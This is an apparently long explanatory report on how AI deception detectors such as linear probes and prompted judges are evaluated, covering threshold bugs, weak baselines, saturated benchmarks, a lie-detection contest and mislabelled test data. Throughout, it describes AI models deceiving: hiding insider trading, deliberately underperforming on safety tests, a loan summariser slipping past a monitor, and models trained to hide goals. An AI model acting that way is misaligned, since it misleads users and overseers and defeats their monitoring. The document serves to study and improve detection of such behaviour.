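None of these errors was visible in the text of the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan found them because the papers' code was public. Leakage can also give a newer, more flexible method a false advantage over a simple one, because flexible models are better at exploiting faint traces of the answer.

A 2023 survey found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, and by 2024 a running list kept by the same researchers had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These are counts of known cases without a total, so they don't give the share of papers affected. Some of the growth must come from more people looking for leakage. The survey and the list show that leakage is common enough to check for in any field, and that reviewers often miss it.

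Raff and colleagues cite a finding that, for three decades, research on detecting malware (malicious software) set its thresholds using information from the test data. Researchers wanted to report recall at a fixed false positive rate, as many AI safety papers do for their detectors. Choosing the threshold on the test cases makes the false positive rate on that test exactly match the target. In use, the threshold has to be set beforehand, and the rate can be quite different.

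### The lie-detecting probe and its threshold

The threshold was also the problem with the lie-detecting probe whose recall Cooney and colleagues corrected, but a different mistake caused it. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built the probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta (*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, 2025). They tested it on responses in which the model deceived someone, for instance by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

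The probe scores each token (a word or part of a word), and a response's score is the average of its token scores. The described method sets the threshold at the score that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens of all harmless responses, took the score that 1% of the *tokens* exceeded, and applied that threshold to whole responses.

Cooney and colleagues could match the published figure only by copying this discrepancy. When they set the threshold as described, recall on a set of roleplaying scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%, so the probe missed about 27 of every 100 deceptive responses instead of 4.

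Recall fell after the correction, so the pooled threshold must have been too low and must have flagged more than 1% of harmless responses. This could happen if the few harmless responses with high scores were short. If all responses were about the same length, the mistake would usually have the opposite effect. Single tokens vary more than averages do, so the pooled threshold would be too high and the probe would look worse than it is.

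Suppose there are 100 harmless responses. Ninety-five have 200 tokens each, with scores that average about 0.1 and never exceed 0.2. The other five have only four tokens each, and their averages are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The pool contains 19,020 tokens, so the top 1% is about 190 tokens. The short responses supply only 20 of those, which means that the cut-off falls among the highest tokens of the long responses, say at 0.2. All five short responses average more than 0.2, so the probe flags 5% of harmless responses. To flag only one response in 100, the threshold has to lie between 0.6 and 0.7. If 96 of 100 deceptive responses average above 0.2 but only 73 average above 0.65, the result looks like this:

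| How the threshold is set | Threshold | Harmless responses flagged | Deceptive responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pooled tokens | 0.2 | 5 in 100 | 96 in 100 |
| On whole responses | 0.65 | 1 in 100 | 73 in 100 |

These scores are invented, and Cooney and colleagues don't report how many harmless responses the old threshold flagged. But the example shows that the correction doesn't change the probe, which ranks responses just as well as before. A team could still have a recall of 96% if it accepted more false alarms than the published result reported.

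Recall can fall sharply when a detector is allowed to flag fewer sessions. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, refitted one detector to several budgets for flagging sessions. Recall was 0.26 with a budget of 1%, 0.44 with 5% or 10%, and 0.69 with 20%. The paper also shows that a correctly fitted threshold can miss its target. In three replications with a budget of 1%, the detector blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% of harmless sessions. The overshoot came from harmless sessions that tied for the highest possible score. A paper should therefore report both the target false positive rate and the measured one.

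The corrected recall has its own uncertainty. The released roleplaying set has about 200 deceptive dialogues, so if Cooney and colleagues used a set of that size, chance alone could move 73.2% by about six points in either direction. They also give a corrected figure only for roleplaying, and the recall for insider trading or deliberate underperformance may have changed by more or by less. (The probe's poor results on models trained to lie are a failure on new data and have nothing to do with this bug.)

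### Caveats, corrections and open code

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were open about their probe's limits, calling its performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception" in their abstract. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the summary on the website of their organisation, Apollo Research, adds that the probe may partly react to text about deception rather than to deception itself. It also lists failures, such as flagging a model that honestly confesses to an earlier deception. The most relevant warning, which Cooney and colleagues repeat, was that small changes like using a different layer could change recall a lot.

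Many readers probably remembered only the number. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a later work of safety research, says that simple models trained on activations "can successfully pinpoint 95-99% of deceptive responses", and the sentence doesn't mention false positives. The correction has been much less prominent. Cooney and colleagues give it a footnote, a sentence and an appendix, but leave it out of their abstract and forum post. Apollo Research's page still had no correction in late July 2026, over a month after the recalibration appeared, and the original authors don't seem to have replied publicly. Cooney and colleagues thank one of them, Bilal Chughtai, for discussions and feedback, but this doesn't show whether Chughtai agrees with the correction.

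Nobody seems to have counted how often detector code contains errors this large, but this probe isn't the only example. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes experiments on whether models scheme, in which no statistically significant effect remained after the researchers fixed a bug in their detector. That bug affected a conclusion about the models, which is potentially worse because a reader interested in the models may never look at the detector.

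Cooney and colleagues found the cause of the probe's error because they could both re-run the open code and rebuild the probe from the paper, then compare the results. If they had only re-run the code, they would presumably have got 96% again, which would have looked like a confirmation. A rebuild alone would have given about 73%, and nobody could have said whether the paper or the rebuild was at fault.

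In another check, *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* recalculated all nine published AUROC values from the scores that Apollo Research had released, and matched them exactly. But recall depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't, so the match could not reveal a problem with the recall figure. A reproduction is useful for a safety decision only if it covers the number that decision depends on.

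The AI Security Institute has released a software package, *lie_detectors*, that lets anyone check its work by loading the trained probes, each with a threshold set to a false positive rate of about 1%. By default, the package loads the version that scored best, which could reintroduce the winner's curse, but the institute also publishes the other versions it tried and their scores.

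## Weak baselines and saturated benchmarks

A published score can hold up after a re-run, a rebuild and a search for leakage and still mislead, because authors usually also claim that the new detector is better than an existing method. That claim depends on the baseline and the benchmark. A weak baseline performs worse than the existing method could, which makes the new detector's lead look larger than it is or makes the detector appear ahead when it isn't. On a saturated benchmark, the best methods all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them, so the top method may be ahead by luck.

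Both problems matter most to someone choosing between detectors, such as a company deciding whether to replace a prompted judge with a probe that needs access to the model's internals.

### What a fair comparison requires

The new detector and the baseline should get equal tuning effort, which means the same training data and a similar search over layers, prompts and settings. Most detectors can gain recall by accepting more false positives, so the comparison should hold one of the two fixed. Researchers usually fix the false positive rate and compare recall. The baseline should be the best method already available, which may not be the one that earlier papers used.

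Authors can break these conditions without hiding anything. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.94 for a new deception probe on models trained to hide a goal, compared with 0.75 for the best probe that Cooney and colleagues tested on such models. But the new probe was trained on 163,016 transcripts covering 28 families of scenario, while the older one was trained on a model's answers about which country a famous city is in. The older figure also averages over two base models, and the newer one covers only one of them. The paper lists these differences in a table. Someone choosing between the two finished probes can still use the gap, but it doesn't show that the new design is better, because the older design might have done as well with the same training data.

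Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, measured how much of their own detector's lead came from unequal tuning. Their detector adds up two directions in a model's activations. One separates deceptive role-play from honest role-play, and the other separates questions the model can answer from questions nobody can answer. They tested it on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced themselves. Its mean AUROC on five of the benchmark's datasets was 0.906, compared with 0.682 for the benchmark's probe. But their detector reads layer 40, while the benchmark's probe reads layer 20. When they trained the benchmark's kind of probe at layer 40, it reached 0.778, so the choice of layer explains over 40% of the apparent lead. Almost all of the rest came from one dataset, about insider trading.

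### Machine learning against physics solvers

The best measurement of how often researchers use weak baselines comes from physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Engineers normally solve these equations with numerical methods, many of which divide space into a grid and time into short steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Machine learning is attractive because a trained network might give a good enough answer much sooner.

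McGreivy and Hakim call a comparison fair if it compares the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and if it uses an efficient numerical method for the problem. The first condition is easy to break. Researchers often run a standard solver on a very fine grid to produce training data, train a network that is faster but less accurate, and then compare its speed with that of the fine-grid run. This is unfair because the standard solver could also run many times faster on a coarser grid.

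They found 82 papers that compared a machine learning method with a standard one on speed or something similar. Machine learning was reported to win in 76 and lose in four, and the other two had similar or mixed results. Of the 76 claimed wins, 60 (79%) relied on a weak baseline, 14 used a fair one and two were unclear. The paper's list of reasons shows that 25 of the 60 used an inefficient numerical method, so the other 35 were weak only because they didn't compare the methods at equal accuracy. Three papers included a stronger baseline in their results or appendix but gave the comparison with the weaker one in their abstracts.

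Even among the ten most-cited papers, only one made a fair comparison. Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. Those that gave a number typically claimed that the new method was 2, 4.1 or 4 to 5 times faster, while claims in the papers with unfair comparisons included 32,253 times and a million times. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that the more impressive a result is, the more likely its baseline was weak. This is partly because a slow baseline increases the reported speedup whatever the quality of the new method.

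A weak baseline might only exaggerate a real advantage, so McGreivy and Hakim also reproduced results from ten of the papers, using stronger baselines. In nine cases, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the one in the paper. In seven, it beat the machine learning method.

The seven-in-ten figure shouldn't be extended to all 76 papers, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on problems in one or two dimensions with regular shapes, and standard methods may do less well elsewhere. The 79% depends on their judgement of which methods are efficient. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, so the true share could be higher.

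### What carries over to detectors

The same cause applies to detectors, since people who build a method know how to get the most out of it and have little reason to spend the same effort on its rival. The trade-off between accuracy and speed also has a close counterpart in the trade-off between recall and false positive rate. Comparing the recall of two detectors at different false positive rates is much the same mistake as comparing the speed of a coarse solution with that of a fine one, because either detector could raise its recall by flagging more.

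The 79% figure doesn't apply to detectors for models that scheme. Numerical methods have decades of engineering behind them, so the physicists had strong baselines available but often didn't compare against them. Scheming detectors have few established alternatives. The most obvious one is a prompted judge, but it improves whenever a company releases a better language model, so a baseline that was strong when the researchers ran it may be weak by the time someone reads the paper.

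A weak baseline also matters less for a detector than for a learned solver, which is of little use if it isn't faster than the alternative. If a probe really has a recall of 90% at a 1% false positive rate, it still has that recall after someone finds a simpler method that does equally well. The weak baseline may lead a team to choose a more complicated detector than it needs, but it doesn't undermine a safety case that relies only on the detector's own recall.

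### Simple methods on the detectors' own benchmarks

Detectors of AI-written text provide a case close to the physics one. Several research groups have released a benchmark together with a specialised detector that does best on it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, took three of these benchmarks, plus one called MAGE whose makers had only compared existing detectors. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each benchmark's training data and added no special components. On three of the four, the results compare with the best published detector as follows:

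| Benchmark | Measure | Published detector | Plain RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews by GPT-4o) | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 63.5% | 100% |
| MAGE (mixed topics) | AUROC | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| MAGE, after paraphrasing | AUROC | 0.750 | 0.782 |
| FAID (academic text) | Accuracy | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| FAID, unseen topics | Accuracy | 62.8% | 72.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, MIRAGE, a small RoBERTa equalled the specialised detector's AUROC and was slightly worse on other measures, while a larger one beat it on all of them. Shen and colleagues say that RoBERTa "matches or exceeds" the leading detector on each benchmark, which slightly overstates the results in the second and fourth rows of the table. But the specialised designs clearly add much less than their papers suggested, and on peer reviews the plain model was far better.

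The earlier papers found large gains partly because they all used the same baseline, a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, without retraining it. The new detectors were trained on examples from the benchmark, so the comparison couldn't show how much of the gain came from better design and how much from relevant training data.

Beating the specialised detectors doesn't make RoBERTa a good detector in general. At a 1% false positive rate, the version trained on peer reviews caught 99.9% of AI-written peer reviews but only 3.4% of the AI-written text in MAGE.

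Simple probes on a model's activations are similarly hard to beat. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment, in the hope that each matches something a person can recognise. Many researchers expected probes to work better on these features than on raw activations, especially when good training data is scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on the features did better on some datasets, but combining them with simple methods didn't consistently improve on combining the simple methods alone.

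That is a stricter test than counting wins, because with enough datasets almost any method will come first on a few by chance. A developer needs to know whether having the extra method available leads to better detectors. The experiments covered many kinds of classification, most of them unrelated to deception, so they don't rule out an advantage for lie detection in particular.

### Baselines that ignore the behaviour

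A comparison can also include a baseline that cannot detect the behaviour in question. If that baseline scores well, a detector can pass the test without detecting the behaviour.

One of the Liars' Bench datasets contains hazardous questions that a model has shown it can answer. The model lies when it then denies knowing the answer. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, 125 of the 139 lies are denials, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial therefore has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of about 7%, though it uses neither the model's activations nor any information about its beliefs. Al Zami and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.916 for this rule and 0.912 for the role-play part of their detector.

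They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," some of which were lies and some true. On these replies, the AUROC of the role-play direction dropped from 0.912 to 0.721. They also scored 1,000 random directions in the model's activations on the same replies, and the top 2.5% reached at least 0.733, so 0.721 is not clearly better than chance. These two checks show that the role-play direction mostly detects the wording of a denial. Without them, a reader could reasonably have taken 0.912 as good evidence that it detects lies about knowledge.

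### A lie-detection contest with one easy test

In July 2026, nineteen teams submitted detectors to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest to build lie detectors for three families of open models, including versions that had learned to lie in various ways. Some detectors could only read and question the suspect model, with the help of a small judge model, while others could also read its activations. A public leaderboard showed each team's average score over two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

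The research group EleutherAI led the leaderboard for most of the month and later published an account of its work. The organisers had supplied several baselines, including a simple prompted judge. Its scores on the two sets, averaged here over the three model families, were very different:

| Detector | Iris AUROC | Notus AUROC | Iris balanced accuracy | Notus balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
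| Simple judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.821 | 0.541 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.901 | 0.763 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.833 |

Iris was close to saturated before the contest began. A month of work on the text-only detector raised its AUROC by 0.005 on Iris and by 0.329 on Notus. If Iris contained 200 lies and 200 honest answers from each model, an AUROC of 0.961 would have a standard error of about 0.01, or about 0.006 after averaging over the three families. A gain of 0.005 would then be too small to distinguish from chance. Almost everything the leaderboard measured about text-only detectors therefore came from Notus.

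Saturation also depends on the metric. The simple judge ranked the Iris transcripts almost perfectly but had a balanced accuracy of only 0.821, because its threshold was badly placed. The contest ranked teams by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC, which left little room for improvement on Iris.

EleutherAI suspects that the judge did well because many of the lies concerned facts about the world, which a judge can check against its own knowledge. To test how far this can go, the group collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 and true for the rest. Although the replies were identical, three judge models reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether one of these judges could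 answer the question correctly worked better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models tend to get the same questions right, so a judge can guess whether the model it is judging could have answered. This may fail when that model is more capable than the judge, which is the case that most concerns people who worry about deceptive AI.

The contest also showed how much a cost limit can affect a comparison. In the first week, a team called yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 by reading transcripts. EleutherAI had 0.71 at that point, and nobody using activations had matched yy. The organisers later disqualified yy's entry because it used a stronger judge than the rules allowed. The limit made sense for a contest, but a company can use a stronger judge, and yy's score was about as high as the 0.89 that EleutherAI eventually reached with access to activations. A detector that wins under such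 a limit may therefore not be the best choice for a company that can use a stronger judge. Prompted judges were also the strongest detectors overall on Liars' Bench, although they couldn't detect the false denials of knowledge.

Two EleutherAI researchers, helped by coding agents, produced about 290 detector variants in the month. Teams could submit to the leaderboard every 30 minutes. With that many attempts, the winner's curse makes small differences at the top untrustworthy, so the group stopped relying on them. Two submissions whose AUROCs differed by only a few thousandths could behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of lie. The researchers assembled their own 28 datasets, with 6,168 examples in total, and looked for detectors that performed well on all of them.

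### High AUROC with low recall

A detector can have a near-perfect AUROC and still miss most true cases at a usable threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and put them under pressure with corrupted files, usage limits or conflicting orders. A language model then compared what each agent told the user with the record of what had happened. Because the agents ran on closed models, the researchers replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model and trained a probe on its activations to find reports containing false claims.

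On transcripts from Gemini agents, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. Its recall depended heavily on the threshold:

| Target false positive rate | Cases caught, out of 37 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 | 56.8% |
| 5% | 37 | 100% |

The two results are consistent because of how AUROC works. For each true case, take the share of harmless cases that score higher. AUROC is 1 minus the average of those shares. In the table, seven cases lie above the 1% threshold, another 14 lie between the 1% and 2% thresholds, and the last 16 lie between 2% and 5%. Placing each group in the middle of its range gives an average share of

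$$\frac{7 \times 0.5\% + 14 \times 1.5\% + 16 \times 3.5\%}{37} \approx 2.2\%$$

and therefore an AUROC of about 0.978, almost exactly the published value. An AUROC of 0.979 is even compatible with a recall of zero at a 1% false positive rate, if about 2% of harmless cases score higher than every true one.

This calculation is approximate because Zhang and colleagues count false positives per turn but recall per transcript. Their agents took 16 turns on average, so a threshold that flags 1% of harmless turns probably flags more than 1% of harmless transcripts. The 18.9% recall is also uncertain because there were only 37 true cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 34%. Even 34% is far below what most people would expect of a detector with an AUROC of 0.979.

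In a more extreme example from Liars' Bench, the plain probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained at layer 40 had an AUROC of 0.936 on false denials of knowledge but caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. They had set that threshold on answers to ordinary instructions. They also set a separate threshold for each dataset, at which a detector flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers. All six detectors they tested this way caught fewer than half of the lies on each of the four models.

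A benchmark that looks saturated may still separate detectors if researchers report recall at a low false positive rate, but it would need enough harmless examples. In a test with 200 honest answers, a 1% false positive rate means only two answers were wrongly flagged.

### Private test sets

Developers can't tune their detectors to a test set if they can't see it or submit to it repeatedly, so contest organisers often keep a private test set and use it only for the final ranking. The final ranking in *Aletheia's Quest* used ten hidden datasets. Nine independent teams had created the contest's data, which made it less likely that all the datasets shared the same quirks.

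By the end of July, the best detector on the public leaderboard had an AUROC of about 0.97. On the eight of ten hidden datasets that Al Zami and colleagues used to score their own detector, the top entry averaged 0.868. Results varied widely by dataset. The best entry reached 0.992 on one dataset of secret-keeping models, but only 0.610 on transcripts of *Blood on the Clocktower*, a party game in which players bluff about their roles. A company whose agents mostly bluff as players do in that game would learn very little from the average.

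An earlier contest produced a larger drop. In 2020, Facebook offered $1 million in prizes for detecting deepfakes (videos altered with AI), and 2,114 participants submitted about 35,000 models. According to Neowin's *Facebook announces the results of its Deepfake Detection Challenge*, the winning model scored 82.56% on the public data and 65.18% on a private set of 10,000 videos.

When a detector scores lower on private test data than on public data, some of the drop may come from tuning to the public data and some from the private data being harder or different. The scores alone don't show how much each contributed. Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after deepfake detection challenge* reports that nobody knew why models that did well on the public data did not do as well on the private data. One guess was that Facebook's own videos differed subtly from genuine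 deepfakes. The cause matters because more careful model selection would help with the first problem, but only better training data or a better method would help with the second.

A private set doesn't ensure a strong baseline either. The rules of *Aletheia's Quest* helped a little by paying prizes only to entries that beat four baseline methods. But each of the six baselines EleutherAI lists averaged an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.57 on Notus, only slightly better than guessing. A private set also gradually loses its value as teams learn their scores on it, since each score reveals a little about its contents.

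### When rankings can be trusted

Someone who only needs to choose the better of two detectors might accept that both scores are inflated and trust the order. The best evidence for doing so comes from image classifiers. For years, researchers had compared classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and many suspected that the field had tuned its methods to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the classifiers largely held, and improvements on the old test went with even larger improvements on the new one. If tuning to the old images had produced the gains, the newest classifiers should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues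 concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

This is reassuring about reusing a test set, but the conditions favoured a stable ranking. The classifiers did the same task and learned from the same training images, so harder photographs lowered all their scores in much the same way. Their accuracies also differed widely, which made the ranking hard to change. The new photographs came from the same sources as the old ones.

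Detectors often meet none of these conditions. A judge checks facts and a probe reads activations, so a new kind of lie may get past one but not the other. EleutherAI tested its surviving linear probes on its wider collection of datasets, and each did very well on at least one dataset and worse than chance on at least one other. A probe that does worse than chance gives higher scores to honest answers than to lies, which no ranking on a familiar test would have predicted.

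The detector that Al Zami and colleagues built beat the plain layer-40 probe by 0.906 to 0.778 on the five Liars' Bench datasets, but lost to it by 0.784 to 0.657 on the eight hidden contest datasets. Those contest scores would have put the probe fifth and the new detector 16th among 30 entries. The contest used different models, and the new detector scored 0.758 there when it could also read the suspect's written reasoning, so the order partly depends on the models and on what the detector can read. But almost all of the new detector's lead on Liars' Bench came from the insider-trading dataset, which was a warning sign even before the contest.

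A published ranking of detectors is more trustworthy if the same detector leads on most of the individual datasets, if its lead is several times larger than the chance variation, and if the researchers measured that lead at a false positive rate acceptable to the team choosing a detector. A ranking is also more reliable when it compares two probes of similar design than when it compares a probe with a judge. If the ranking falls short on any of these points, the team would do better to test both detectors, along with the simplest available judge, on a few hundred of its own labelled transcripts.

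## Whether the test examples are labelled correctly

Researchers score a detector by comparing its flags with the labels on the test examples, so the score is only as reliable as those labels. Even a detector that beats a strong baseline on a reproducible test can detect the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. Many supposed tests of honesty in language models lack it because they check whether answers are true, and a more capable model gives more true answers without being any more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, and reports that most leading models score highly on truthfulness tests but are quite prone to lie under pressure.

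Emails are easy to label as spam because the recipient can say whether they were unwanted, and the sender's state of mind doesn't matter. Strategic deception is much harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. To label a transcript, a researcher therefore has to know what the model believed and wanted, and the transcript may show neither. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have the confidently labelled examples needed to test deception detectors.

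### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that doesn't need the toilet may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player who bluffs acts on a guess about what an opponent will believe, and would play differently if that guess changed. Only the poker player is clearly deceiving strategically. The dog's owner could test whether the dog is doing so by looking sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit.

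Many models that researchers have trained to lie may have learned only a conditioned response, with no intent to deceive. One team fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, and it probably learned to respond to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model that summarises loan applications is harder to label. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The model might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might only have picked up a habit of criticism, and the summaries could look the same either way.

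Labels can also be wrong because the model is role-playing. In one MASK scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which the benchmark labels as dishonest. But it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. A model that treats a prompt as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor speaking false lines isn't trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly said no. The question may have made them suspicious, but Gemini described its posture and voice before anyone asked. The insider-trading scenario, which supplied most of Al Zami and colleagues' lead on Liars' Bench, also gives the model a character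 to play, a trading bot called Alpha.

Harm Pressure, another Liars' Bench dataset, gives the model no character to play. It contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, and the user says that a correct answer will help to make a bioweapon and demands a single letter. If a model that normally answers correctly picks a wrong letter under these conditions, the dataset labels the answer a lie. Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user, which suggests that it may not have been trying to deceive. It may have read the demand for a single letter as ruling out a refusal. It may also have wanted to deceive the user but been unable to hide this, in which case the label is right.

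A prompt can even change what a model believes. Researchers often ask a question in a neutral setting, record the answer as the model's belief, and count a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie. This works only if the model's belief stays the same in both settings. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. After a MASK prompt, or a prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen, telling it to stop role-playing was usually enough. They conclude that the plain statement that it was Qwen had changed the model's belief about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was sincere. But the difference could also arise because only a prompt to pretend gives the model a role that it can drop.

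How much these doubts matter depends on what the detector is for. If a bank's trading agent hides an illegal trade, the bank has a problem whether or not the agent treats the situation as a story, so a detector that flags such transcripts could still be useful. The doubts matter more when a detector is used to support a claim that a model has no secret goal, because the detector must have worked on models that really had one.

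### How many labels are doubtful

Smith and colleagues argue mostly from individual examples, while Cooney and colleagues checked labels in bulk, using a model that doesn't refuse harmful questions. They started with WMDP, the question set used for Harm Pressure. The model's answer differed from the marked answer for 20% of the questions. It classified 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. The model could be wrong too, but manual spot checks found a similar error rate, so perhaps a third of the question set is mislabelled.

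The checker then reviewed Harm Pressure transcripts from Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the transcripts labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Some of the disputed labels may still be correct. A model that always gives the same mistaken answer when asked neutrally, but a different one under pressure, may be lying even if the new answer happens to be true. But the higher rate among the lies is a bad sign. A model is more likely to change its answer to a faulty question for no particular reason, and Harm Pressure can count that change as a lie, so faulty questions are probably more common among the transcripts labelled as lies. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects published results.

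Labelling problems are worse in some tests than in others. In another team's version of the same test, the checker flagged only one label as plainly wrong, and Cooney and colleagues judged that label correct. But when Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues reviewed their own labels for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), they changed about 25% of them.

Labels can also miss lies. MASK checks each reply against a single fact. In one scenario, a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know of any rodents. The model admits that they do, but makes up a claim that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the reply honest because the model told the truth about the one fact being checked. A language model that read the whole transcript classified the reply as deceptive, and Smith and colleagues frequently preferred such classifications to the benchmark's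 labels. But if those classifications were used as the labels, that language model would score 100% by definition.

Even model organisms can be hard to label, although researchers choose what the models lie about. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. For three families, the makers had checked only that the model misbehaved as intended. Three others had some evidence, such as apt hints about a secret word that never appeared in the training data, but a learned association could also produce those hints.

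The strongest evidence came from models trained to assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. If a model holds this belief, the belief should affect tasks that don't mention the user's gender, such as translating "I went" into French, where the verb form can show the speaker's gender. On such tasks, an earlier model trained to assume a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. The versions Cooney and colleagues trained assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on a newer one. Even a model that fully held the belief would not reach 100%, because it could do some of the tasks without using the belief.

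The choice of base model may explain some of this. Many model organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about its own behaviour. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and it falsely confessed to them in 31 of 160 answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in one and four answers respectively. A model with so little insight may not know about an objective that researchers have trained into it, in which case denying the objective isn't lying.

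### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 transcripts, 500 labelled "lie" and 500 labelled "honest", and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. A perfect detector, which flags every real lie and nothing else, would flag 450 transcripts in the "lie" group and 50 in the "honest" group. Its measured results would be 90% recall, a 10% false positive rate and a balanced accuracy of 0.90.

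The same detector looks far worse with a strict limit on false positives. At a limit of 1%, it can flag only five of the transcripts labelled "honest". But the 50 real lies among them score higher than every truly honest transcript, so the threshold has to rise until it excludes 45 of those lies. If the labelling errors are random, this threshold also excludes about 90% of the real lies labelled "lie". The detector then flags only about 45 of the 500 transcripts with that label, so a perfect detector has a measured recall of about 9%.

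Random errors do at least keep detectors in the right order on average. If a share $e$ of the labels in each group is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the detector's own mistakes, then

$$\text{measured balanced accuracy} = 0.5 + (1-2e)(\text{true balanced accuracy} - 0.5)$$

With 10% wrong labels, every detector's score moves a fifth of the way towards 0.5.

Errors that follow a pattern can reverse the order. Imagine that the team labelled a transcript "lie" whenever the model's answer changed under pressure. Fifty of the changed answers came from confusion, and 50 of the unchanged ones came with a lie about some other detail, like the one about the rodents. A detector that only checks whether the answer changed will agree with every label:

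| Detector | Balanced accuracy with correct labels | With 10% random errors | With 10% errors that follow the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Checks only whether the answer changed | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Someone choosing by the scores in the last column would pick the worse detector. A larger test wouldn't help if the team labelled the examples by the same rule.

Published errors may be larger than 10%. If every disagreement that Cooney and colleagues found in Harm Pressure were a wrong label, a perfect detector would reach a balanced accuracy of only 0.765 there.

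### Why tests favour lies that researchers can already find

A model's written reasoning sometimes includes an explicit intention to deceive, which makes labelling easy. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for the models of 2025, because those models struggled to deceive in complicated ways without writing out a plan. But if researchers rely on the reasoning alone, they will label a model honest when it deceives without writing about it. They will then count a detector's correct identification of that deception as a false positive.

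Cooney and colleagues describe a more general circularity. To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can already find, but the lies that no method can find matter most to a safety case about hidden goals.

In their own tests, Cooney and colleagues trained model organisms to reason openly about a hidden behaviour and then deny it in the answer. They discarded transcripts in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of a belief that contradicted the answer, and they acknowledge that this selection favoured the judge that read the reasoning. That judge had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the other three detectors.

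An invented example shows how much such selection could matter. A model tells 100 lies and mentions 60 of them in its reasoning, and researchers can verify only those 60. A judge catches 57 of the 60 and none of the other 40, while a probe catches 70% of each group. Measured on the 60 verifiable lies, the judge's recall is 95% and the probe's is 70%. Measured on all 100, the judge's recall falls to 57% and the probe's stays at 70%.

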